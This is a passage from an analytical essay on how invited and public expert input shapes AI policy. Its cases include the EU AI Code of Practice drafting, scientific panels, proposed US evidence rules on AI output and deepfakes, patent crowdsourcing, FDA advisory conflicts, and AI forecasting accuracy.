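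The AI Office combined invited and self-selected input. In September 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It also let interested organisations and individuals register to take part, and about 1,000 did. An initial consultation drew nearly 430 submissions, according to the first draft. After that, participants could comment at meetings or in writing, usually within about two weeks.

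The chairs had little more time than the commenters. Their second draft came out in December 2024, and they acknowledged in the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had only a short time between receiving feedback and publishing. They had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding essential details and making the duties more proportionate. The third draft followed on March 11, 2025, with comments due by March 30, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, a consumer organisation. BEUC nevertheless welcomed the openness of the process.

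### Separate meetings for the companies

Providers of AI models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups using interviews and leaked lobbying papers, reports that 15 US companies were invited, nearly half the total. Everyone else joined large online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

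A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, which offered dedicated workshops to model providers and national governments but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society and other businesses to additional ones.

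Separate meetings can be justified. The providers know how their models work and would have to carry out the code, so the chairs needed to question them in detail. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Commission had also included civil society when the Act didn't oblige it to. The bigger problem is that other participants couldn't respond to what the companies said. A university engineer, for example, might have been able to spot an exaggerated claim about the cost of a test but wouldn't have heard it. Sources told the campaigners that the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but didn't.

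Companies also complained. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper filed in Germany's parliamentary register, objected that "members of civil society" were leading the working groups.

### What changed, and who had asked

The campaigners compared the second and third drafts with what companies had requested in private.

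| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Known requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that providers must assess | On a list of risks to consider | Google and Microsoft asked for this move in identical words |
| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Providers carry out "due diligence" | Providers make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information | Google and Microsoft objected that they would have to prove compliance |
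| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Providers make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technology companies objected to the copyright measures generally |

The first row is the best evidence of influence, because the request was specific and the change matched it. The campaigners conclude from the identical wording that the two companies coordinated, but both could have copied from a trade association.

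Even this match doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. The chairs may have decided that discrimination did not fit the Act's definition of a systemic risk. They may also have been responding to the Commission. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The change suited both the companies and the Commission, so we can't tell from the drafts which had more influence. The chairs could have made this clearer by publishing a reason for each major change, as US agencies must do when they answer significant comments.

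The pressure continued after the third draft, when the US government sent the Commission a letter criticising the code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting ended.

The companies also had bargaining power, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign. One civil society participant told the campaigners that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Meta still refused to sign after the final version came out on July 10, 2025.

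CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology industry association, called the final code a disproportionate burden. Safety advocates and civil society groups thought the drafters had deferred too much to companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the code was balanced, because both would have had reason to complain about almost any text, since doing so might win them concessions in the next revision.

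The Commission still had to decide whether the code was adequate. It says it can only judge the code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. An official who can only accept or reject the whole document will probably accept a doubtful clause to save the rest. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy used to develop their models, and a member of the European Parliament complained that the code allows exceptions. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in February 2026.

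### Conflicts of interest

The AI Office chose the chairs partly for their independence, but it also hired consultants to support the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaign groups took this to the Ombudsman in June 2025. The contract's terms barred firms with "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". One consultancy, Wavestone, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The third contractor, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members.

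Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. How much they matter depends on the work the consultants do. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. With hundreds of submissions and a few weeks to read them, the person who writes the summary can decide which objections the chairs see. Rules that cover only the named experts don't address this influence.

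The EU's newer scientific panel, which helps enforce the AI Act, has a clearer rule. Its members can't work for or have a contract with a provider of AI models during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The ban would not by itself exclude someone who left an AI company the week before joining, or who owns shares in one. Outsiders can look for such ties in the declarations, if they are complete.

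A looser approach is to have members serve "in a personal capacity", as they do on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They don't speak for their employers, but they can still have a financial interest, and some of the UN panel's members come from the private sector.

Individual advisers can cause the same problems as panels. In 2026 the Commission made Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, its special envoy for industrial AI. Campaigners objected that Snabe also held millions of euros of shares in AI and other companies, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. In September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's failure to answer the campaigners' letter, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The Ombudsman has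 not found that the appointment broke any rule.

### Panels that report on the science

Three larger bodies mostly assess evidence and leave the writing of rules to others.

| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60 | Nearly 100 for the 2025 edition | 40 |
| Selection | Open call, then appointment by the Commission, with limits by country | Experts from 30 countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Open call, nomination by the Secretary-General, then appointment by the General Assembly |
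| Term | Two years, renewable | None fixed; experts contribute to an edition | Three years |
| Main work | Advice and warnings to regulators | A review of research on risks from general-purpose AI | Annual reports on opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Recent milestone | Members appointed June 2026 | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

The EU panel is the only one of the three with a direct role in enforcement. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk, even if it falls below the Act's training-compute threshold. An alert is a good use of invited experts because it concerns one model and later tests may show whether the experts were right. The Commission also appointed a separate Advisory Forum of 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement*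 (2026). At least formally, this separates the representation of interests from technical advice.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to record both agreement and disagreement among scientists without recommending policies, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). The report also says that any snapshot of such a fast-moving field will need revision. The panel plans short briefs between its annual reports and will publish its first full report in 2027. The ban on recommendations makes it harder for governments to use the panel to endorse what they already wanted, but experts can still choose which risks to emphasise.

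### Whether panels repeat the convener's views

In theory, even an honest official may pick experts whose views already sound sensible. The California group agreed with Newsom on several points. Newsom's veto message had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models and ignoring how people use them. Bommasani and colleagues likewise saw promise in basing rules on measured risks and real-world effects. But they also gave technical reasons for doubting compute thresholds, and a panel may agree with its convener because the shared view is right.

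Although Li had opposed the vetoed bill, the group backed two of the bill's measures, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group and used its report to argue for SB 53.

Newsom's influence shows more clearly in the choice of subject. The group concentrated on frontier models because that was how it understood the governor's request. It left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres. Public comment on the draft let outsiders correct the group's findings but not change the subject. When commenters asked for more on jobs, or on rules for particular uses of AI, the group added their points to a list of topics for future work.

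The Commission had more ways to steer its code. It chose the chairs, hired the support staff, set the timetable and decided whether to approve the result. The chairs knew that a code the Commission disliked might never take effect, so they had reason to anticipate its wishes even if nobody told them what to write.

A panel convened by many governments should be harder for any one of them to steer, but its experts may agree only on statements too weak to offend anyone. The UN panel's first report is some evidence against this. According to the United Nations (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities.

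### Whom panels leave out

The evidence that panels draw on a small group of experts is stronger. All 23 contributors to the California report came from its three leaders' institutions. Four of them, including Bommasani, also helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as did three of the 24 reviewers, including Bengio. The two reports therefore aren't fully independent.

The same idea can also reach policymakers through both invited and self-selected input. The California group's advice used marginal risk, the standard that many commenters had recommended to NTIA in 2024. Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor had written together about the governance of downloadable models, and Kapoor's paper had helped to spread the idea of marginal risk. SB 53 now excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

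Open calls for members bring in people officials don't know. More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. The Commission must appoint at least one expert from each member state to the EU panel, and no more than three from any country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. These limits spread seats among countries more reliably than among schools of thought. Five of the EU panel's 60 members are current or former members of a single research centre at the University of Cambridge. They may be excellent choices and may disagree with one another, but they have probably read and discussed much of the same work.

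Publishing a draft for comment is an easier way to reach experts the organizers don't know than enlarging a panel. In California, 24 reviewers had already read the draft, but people who commented through a web form over three weeks pointed out developments it had missed.

How officials handle outside comments matters as much as whether they allow them. In the EU's online meetings, participants voted on questions, and the most popular ones reached the chairs first. If only one participant knew that a proposed test fails on a certain kind of model, that person would have had trouble winning votes because few others would have understood the question. Their best chance of raising the problem was to send a written comment.

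## One AI evidence rule that went through both channels

The judges and lawyers who write evidence rules for the US federal courts have used both channels on proposed Rule 707, which covers AI output offered in court without an expert witness. They published a draft in August 2025 and took comments from anyone until February 2026. In October 2026 they consulted invited experts, as they had at two symposia earlier in the project.

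The rule would close a gap in Rule 702, which requires a judge to check an expert's opinion before the jury hears it. The opinion has to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. But instead of an expert, a lawyer could call the technician who ran a face recognition program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the program works. The opposing lawyer can cross-examine the technician but not the program, and Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

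The Texas Law Review's *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the published draft, which had two sentences. The first would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet them. The second would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments."

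### Who wrote in

The committee had received no comments when it met on November 5, according to minutes in a later agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Several of the main letters date from February, including two from the 16th, the last day for comments. Comments filed that late leave others no time to correct mistakes in them. But Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science researcher, wrote only after seeing many negative comments, so early opposition can prompt experts to comment when they would otherwise have stayed silent.

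The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it. The agenda book gives a total of more than 70, which may include late letters. Over the same months, the committee also took comments on a change to Rule 609, which governs the use of a witness's criminal record. Only 15 people or groups wrote about that change, and all but one strongly supported it.

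The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents plaintiffs' trial lawyers, doubted that judges would apply Rule 707 consistently. The draft's explanatory note cited a mercury thermometer as an example of a simple scientific instrument. AAJ pointed out that a thermometer is very different from a Google Maps search and isn't even a machine that generates evidence. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, had expected judges to use good sense and apply the rule only to machines that imitate human thinking.

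Two other lawyers' groups made opposite predictions. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL, 2026) feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts, because experts are expensive and police and prosecutors want to save money. The American College of Trial Lawyers (ACTL) endorsed the rule because it expected the rule to stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards that apply to human experts.

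Which prediction is right depends on what judges do now. If they already insist on an expert, a rule for evidence offered without one could make that evidence easier to admit. If they let such evidence in through a technician, the rule would make it harder to admit. Trial lawyers know more about this than engineers do. At the committee's May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department said that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that the department would prefer to have no Rule 707. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence.

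The committee's tally sorts the comments by position, so it doesn't show how many came from people who build or test AI systems. Its May report and minutes name commenters on Rule 707 including the American Civil Liberties Union, the New York City Bar Association, the Innocence Project and the Justice Department, but no scientific or engineering body. *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) came from the Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise. The open channel attracted lawyers with different clients and interests, but technical specialists appear much less in the record.

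### What the comments changed

At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee considered a revised draft.

| Issue | August 2025 draft | May 2026 draft | Knowledge needed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | "Artificial intelligence", as a federal statute defines it | Technical and legal |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps | Mostly legal |
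| Standard of reliability | A reference to Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out | Mostly legal |
| Need for an expert | None | Normal, except in "exceptional circumstances" | Technical and legal |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | In the rule itself | Legal |

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, presented the new coverage, the end of the instruments exemption and the notice requirement as responses to the comments. This is better evidence of influence than most studies of rulemaking have, because researchers usually have to infer a comment's effect by comparing texts.

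The revised draft's explanatory note advises judges to consider warning jurors that a machine's output can be wrong, and this advice did not come from the comments. The committee had tentatively approved wording for such an instruction by the time of its December 2025 report, which followed a November meeting at which it had no comments to read. The suggested warning still refers to "machine-generated evidence", the term that commenters had persuaded the committee to drop from the rule.

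Some requests failed. In written testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for the first of two hearings, one witness argued for standards designed for machines instead of "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". That vocabulary can be ambiguous when the evidence comes from a face recognition program, where "sufficient facts or data" might mean the photographs that developers used to train it or the one photograph in the case. Capra recommended against separate standards because the same AI output would then be subject to one test when presented by an expert and another when presented without one.

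The committee instead put its advice about machines in the explanatory note, where it advised judges to ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether others can reproduce the output.

The question that most needed technical advice was whether a party must produce an expert. Capra offered three versions. One always required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable. Another normally required an expert but allowed other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. The strictest also required the expert to testify at trial, so Rule 707 would have added almost nothing to Rule 702. Members preferred the middle version.

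In that version, the expert explains how the system reliably produced the evidence. For many AI systems, this may be weaker proof than a good test on similar cases, because the test gives an error rate, while specialists often can't trace how a large model reached a particular answer. But someone still has to tell the judge whether the test cases are similar, and lawyers can't question a printed report. The committee's note partly deals with this by letting an expert rely on validation studies when nobody can explain the system's reasoning.

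The new definition may also be too broad. It covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Read literally, that includes a thermostat. The explanatory note adds a passage from the same statute about how AI systems build models from what they perceive, which would probably exclude a thermostat. The rule would also apply only where a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same conclusion. Even so, Shapiro pointed out that the Justice Department uses a different definition, and committee members wanted technologists to look at theirs.

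Technologists could also have corrected an error in the note. According to the draft, nobody can explain some AI results "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". In fact, AI systems are usually hard to explain because people struggle to work out what all their weights do together. The error was still in the draft after two hearings and dozens of comments.

But lawyers did supply a useful technical distinction. Police use software made by Cellebrite to extract data from phones. Owens told the committee that a straightforward copy of a phone may need no expert, but that this changes if someone feeds the data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who had testified in January, drew the same distinction, using the example of software that identifies a suspect's most important contacts. She said that under current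 law a judge could admit the software's conclusion through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

### A second draft, on deepfakes

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, which are AI fabrications presented as genuine. At present, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is genuine. A witness who recognises the people in a video can provide that evidence, even if the video is fake.

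Under the draft, a party who objects to an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. At that point, a witness who merely recognises the people in a video would not be enough.

At the May meeting, Shapiro asked how anyone could get past the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking for clues outside the image, such as which device the file came from. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might pass the first step just by swearing not to be the person in the video. Capra replied that a judge would have to find the evidence sufficient and that a bare claim would fail. The answer depends partly on how well software and specialists can detect fakes, a technical question the three lawyers couldn't settle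 among themselves.

They also disagreed about whether a rule was needed. Some members said that judges had long experience with forgeries and that presenting a deepfake in court is already a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued in 2020 that courts have the tools they need, and still holds that view, according to a talk summarised by Starling Lab (2026). Other committee members thought that deepfakes differ from older forgeries because anyone can make one cheaply, they are hard to detect, and a video can make a strong impression on a jury.

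### A survey of judges

Comments and expert panels can't show how often judges face deepfake claims, because neither covers a known share of cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, therefore surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges. About 45% replied, and 15 of those 931 judges (1.6%) had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake.

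Of the judges without such experience, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering such a claim, as the draft rule would, but a narrow majority still wanted the rules amended.

The survey is good evidence that federal judges rarely hear these claims, but weaker evidence that deepfakes are rare. Judges can report only the deepfakes that somebody noticed, and the most convincing ones are the least likely to draw an objection. In one case from the survey, a defendant had fabricated audio or video evidence that led to someone else's indictment. The defendant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, so no judge had to rule on whether the recording was genuine.

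Furman pointed out that state courts may also see more deepfakes than federal courts, especially in family cases. Because the survey was about deepfakes, it doesn't settle whether parties are already using openly acknowledged AI output without experts. A similar survey on that question could test the Justice Department's claim that the problem behind Rule 707 hasn't yet appeared.

The Justice Department was preparing its own survey of administrative law judges, who decide disputes within government agencies. One committee member asked why the department wasn't surveying the government's trial lawyers, who handle evidence in federal court. A department official agreed that surveying them would be a useful next step.

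### Another open round or invited experts

The committee then had to choose between the two channels. Furman suggested publishing the deepfake draft to learn from the public and technologists, even though the committee might not be ready to propose a rule. Rene Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, saw no harm in this. Another member objected that the committee normally publishes a draft when it is ready to change the rules, so the public might misunderstand a draft published just to gather information.

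As an alternative, Judge James Dever, who chairs the supervising Standing Committee, described how the committee on criminal rules had invited subject experts to a small conference and gone through a working draft with them before publishing it. Capra reminded members that technical and legal experts at their two earlier symposia had called generative AI a real problem. But those events were mostly introductions to AI, the technology had advanced a great deal since, and members now wanted advice on actual wording.

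The committee chose to hold a conference and put both rules on its agenda. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* that this meant a long delay. The deepfake rule could not have taken effect before December 2028 even if the committee had published the draft that summer, and the conference would add about a year.

Capra proposed a panel of AI experts to explain how the technology was changing and which terms the rules should use, followed by a panel of criminal and civil litigators. Furman asked for suggestions about whom to invite. Shapiro offered to help find panellists, although the Justice Department opposed Rule 707 and its prosecutors would have to meet the rule's requirements. The department knows many forensic specialists, so its suggestions could have been good, but a committee with no technologists among its members would have had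 trouble noticing if the people it suggested all favoured one side.

### The same people in both channels

Roth's role shows how hard it is to separate the two channels. Roth attended the November meeting, before any comments arrived, and its minutes list Roth apart from the members of the public who were watching. Roth then volunteered as a witness in January and returned as an invited guest in May. The May minutes record that Roth had been involved in developing Rule 707 "from the beginning". Any influence Roth had therefore can't be credited to the open channel alone.

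Outside groups can also reach the committee's leaders at the groups' own events. Furman and Capra joined an "open mic" discussion of Rule 707 at a membership meeting of Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), the group of corporations and defence lawyers that later suggested topics for the October session. According to LCJ, nearly 200 member lawyers took part in the programme, which a Microsoft lawyer helped lead. Unlike people who only sent a comment, the group could hear the drafters' thinking and respond immediately.

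In its letter about October, LCJ asked the committee to consider whether a party can properly challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Criminal defence lawyers had raised much the same concern about the first draft. Although the groups are very different, both represent defendants who could face this evidence, so their agreement may be less independent than it looks.

### The October session

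The committee scheduled its meeting for October 15 in Boston. The public could watch but not take part, according to a notice reproduced by Govly (2026). Anyone who spotted a mistake in an expert's statement would therefore have had to write to the committee afterwards. That is still better than the closed workshops on the EU's code of practice.

The next day, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about deepfakes in US courts. OpenAI said courts may have no reliable way to spot them. Developers are well placed to know this because they can test detection methods on their own systems' output. The admission is unflattering to companies that make such systems, which gives it some credibility, but it also suits a developer that doesn't want to be responsible for building a detector.

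The committee had also heard the warning before, in May, when Capra told members that even the companies that develop AI tools couldn't find a reliable way to detect fabrications. OpenAI's statement gave that claim a better source. It also strengthened Shapiro's objection to the deepfake draft, because if software can't identify a fake, a party challenging the evidence has to rely on other evidence, such as the file's history or testimony about where someone was on the day in question.

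The October session and the earlier comments are not a fair test of the two channels, because the invited experts had a second rule to discuss and a later draft that the comments had already changed. If they had seen the August 2025 draft first, they might have objected to "machine-generated" just as quickly. The sequence shows that open comments can improve a rule's wording and reveal where a committee needs technical help. It leaves open whether invited experts give more accurate answers, because nobody put the same technical questions to both groups and checked the results.

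Expert advice had not settled the matter by early November 2026, when Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described disputes over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. It reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For the deepfake rule, that would be close to the committee's plan in May to perfect a draft and keep it in reserve until judges needed it. Having a draft ready could save years in an emergency, but only if its definitions still fit the technology by then.

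## What tests of accuracy show

Testing an expert's accuracy requires comparing a specific claim with evidence that didn't come from the expert. For example, if a commenter writes that an AI hiring program wrongly rejects 3% of qualified applicants, an independent auditor can measure the rate. The broader claim that AI hiring programs are unreliable can't be scored, because almost any result would fit it.

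To measure the accuracy of a whole channel of expert input, a researcher needs all its checkable claims, including the ones that turned out right. Larsen's examples of badly sourced facts in amicus briefs therefore don't give an error rate for briefs in general. The researcher also needs answers to the same questions from people who came through another channel, and a simple guess to compare the answers with.

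### Volunteers at the Patent Office

To decide whether an invention is new, a patent examiner must search for "prior art", such as earlier patents and articles that already describe it. US examiners have between eight and 25 hours for all their work on an application. From June 2007 to June 2009, volunteers in a pilot called Peer-to-Patent searched for prior art relevant to applications in computing and business methods. They posted what they found on a website run by New York Law School, which sent the examiner up to ten of the best references before the first decision.

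Finding earlier documents that describe an invention suits volunteers better than most technical tasks do. A patent examiner who knows the field can check each document's date and contents, so it hardly matters who sent it or why.

Jack Harvey, who directed one of the Patent Office's computing divisions, reported a survey of 26 examiners in the pilot. It found that 59% thought the volunteers' prior art was helpful and 36% had used it in rejecting applications, but only 24% said it included information their own searches had missed. With so few examiners, one changed answer would move a figure by about four points.

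Even when an examiner uses a document to reject an application, it may not stop a bad patent. Examiners turn down most applications at first, allowing only 11.4% of those filed between 1996 and 2005 in the first decision. Applicants can then argue or narrow their claims, and many eventually get a patent. Mitra-Kahn and Kim, in *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, therefore waited until nearly all the applications had a final outcome, then compared 221 from the pilot with 567 others in the same technical classes.

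Simple averages could be misleading because applicants chose whether to join the pilot. Those who joined were more often small businesses or independent inventors, and less often sought a patent in Europe as well. To account for this, Mitra-Kahn and Kim used the delays of months that some applications face before publication because a form or drawing is missing. Delayed applicants had more reason to join, since the pilot moved applications up the queue for free. If delay affects the outcome only by making applicants more likely to join, it works somewhat like a lottery for places in the pilot, and researchers can use it to estimate the pilot's effect.

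| Per application | Pilot average | Comparison average | Estimated effect of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being allowed | 66% | 62% | 35 points lower (borderline) |
| Requests to continue after a final rejection | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1.5 more |
| Examiner's search reports | 1.93 | 2.04 | 2.4 more |
| References the examiner added after the first decision | 2.75 | 3.48 | Nearly 6 more |

Mitra-Kahn and Kim conclude from the last column that the pilot burdened examiners without weeding out weak patents any better than usual. But the averages point in the opposite direction, and the estimates can't describe a typical application in the pilot, because subtracting 2.4 search reports from an average of 1.93 gives a negative number. The estimates may hold only for applicants who joined because of a delay. Or delays may not be random enough for a fair comparison, since an applicant who forgets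 the drawings may also handle the later stages badly.

Mitra-Kahn and Kim also analyzed the pilot applications alone and found that extra references from volunteers had no detectable effect on whether the examiner allowed the patent. This is stronger evidence against the idea, though a yes-or-no outcome misses one possible benefit of good prior art, which is a patent with narrower claims.

The crowd was also small, with an average of 5.3 people registered for each application, some of whom posted nothing. Volunteers sent an average of 2.7 references per application. If each person had a 1% chance of knowing the decisive document, a group that size would find it about 5% of the time. Law students also recruited reviewers by contacting universities, companies, journals and blogs, so this open channel depended partly on invitations. The volunteers did find relevant documents, but there is no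 good evidence that they improved the examiners' final decisions. The Patent Office ended the programme in 2011.

### Weak sources and financial ties

When researchers can't check a claim directly, they can look at its sources. Natalie Hemmerich and colleagues did this for comments on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (2017) examined key comments on whether to limit flavours. Opponents of regulation were more likely to rely on sources that had not passed peer review and that had conflicts of interest.

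Poor sources are a reason for doubt, but company-funded research can still be right. The study also covers only one issue in one rulemaking, and key comments may differ from the rest. Tran and colleagues found that the research cited in AI comments is split nearly evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed articles, so peer review would be an especially crude test for AI. An agency that ignored all preprints would lose much of the newest evidence, good and bad.

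Invited experts are easier to study on the FDA's drug advisory committees, where members vote in public and disclose financial ties. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the result of any vote studied.

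*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used 15 years of votes and found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it than members with no ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors were no more likely to do so. If AI experts behave similarly, a court should worry more about a professor with grants from one developer than about one with grants from several.

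Neither study shows who was right about the drugs, since a member with a conflict of interest may still vote for a drug that deserves approval. Later outcomes can't fully settle this, because drugs that the FDA turns down seldom reach patients, so nobody learns whether the members who opposed them were too cautious. A vote also combines a factual belief, such as how often the drug damages the liver, with a judgement about how much damage is acceptable. Researchers could score the factual part if, before voting, members wrote down the rate they expected.

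### AI forecasts that have come due

Participants in forecasting tournaments do give such numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to forecast AI progress, climate technology and other subjects. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the chance each group had given to four AI results that came true.

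| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

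Both groups expected too little progress, and the specialists were closer every time. The four results are not fully independent, though, because they all reflect the same general improvement in language models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar error in an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH.

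The climate specialists also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect their own field to move quickly, which makes them more accurate when it does, so that accuracy doesn't necessarily show that they understand the subject better. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

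Individual specialists and superforecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving figures, which suit such formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend. Combining forecasts also can't remove a bias that most forecasters share, and most shared one on AI.

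The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), selects experts more as an official would choose advisers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, chosen because policymakers would be inclined to consult them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

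In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists to predict the longest software task that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR credited one model with 3.1 hours.

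By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. An official who had learned from the 2022 tournament that superforecasters underestimate AI progress, and adjusted their forecast to compensate, might have made it less accurate.

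People who volunteer forecasts can also do well, at least over short periods. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which invites readers to take a survey, reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, so these results don't show that volunteers are better than the people recruited in 2022.

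The results used to judge forecasts can also be revised. After publishing its comparison, Epoch AI changed the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The revision would have cut the error of a 72% forecast from 5.7 percentage points to 0.6.

Public forecasting platforms supply a much larger sample. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that covered about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. The study found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subject areas, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential ones. These platforms record each forecast as a number and later compare it with the outcome, whereas people who send comments to federal agencies can be wrong for years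 without anyone keeping track.

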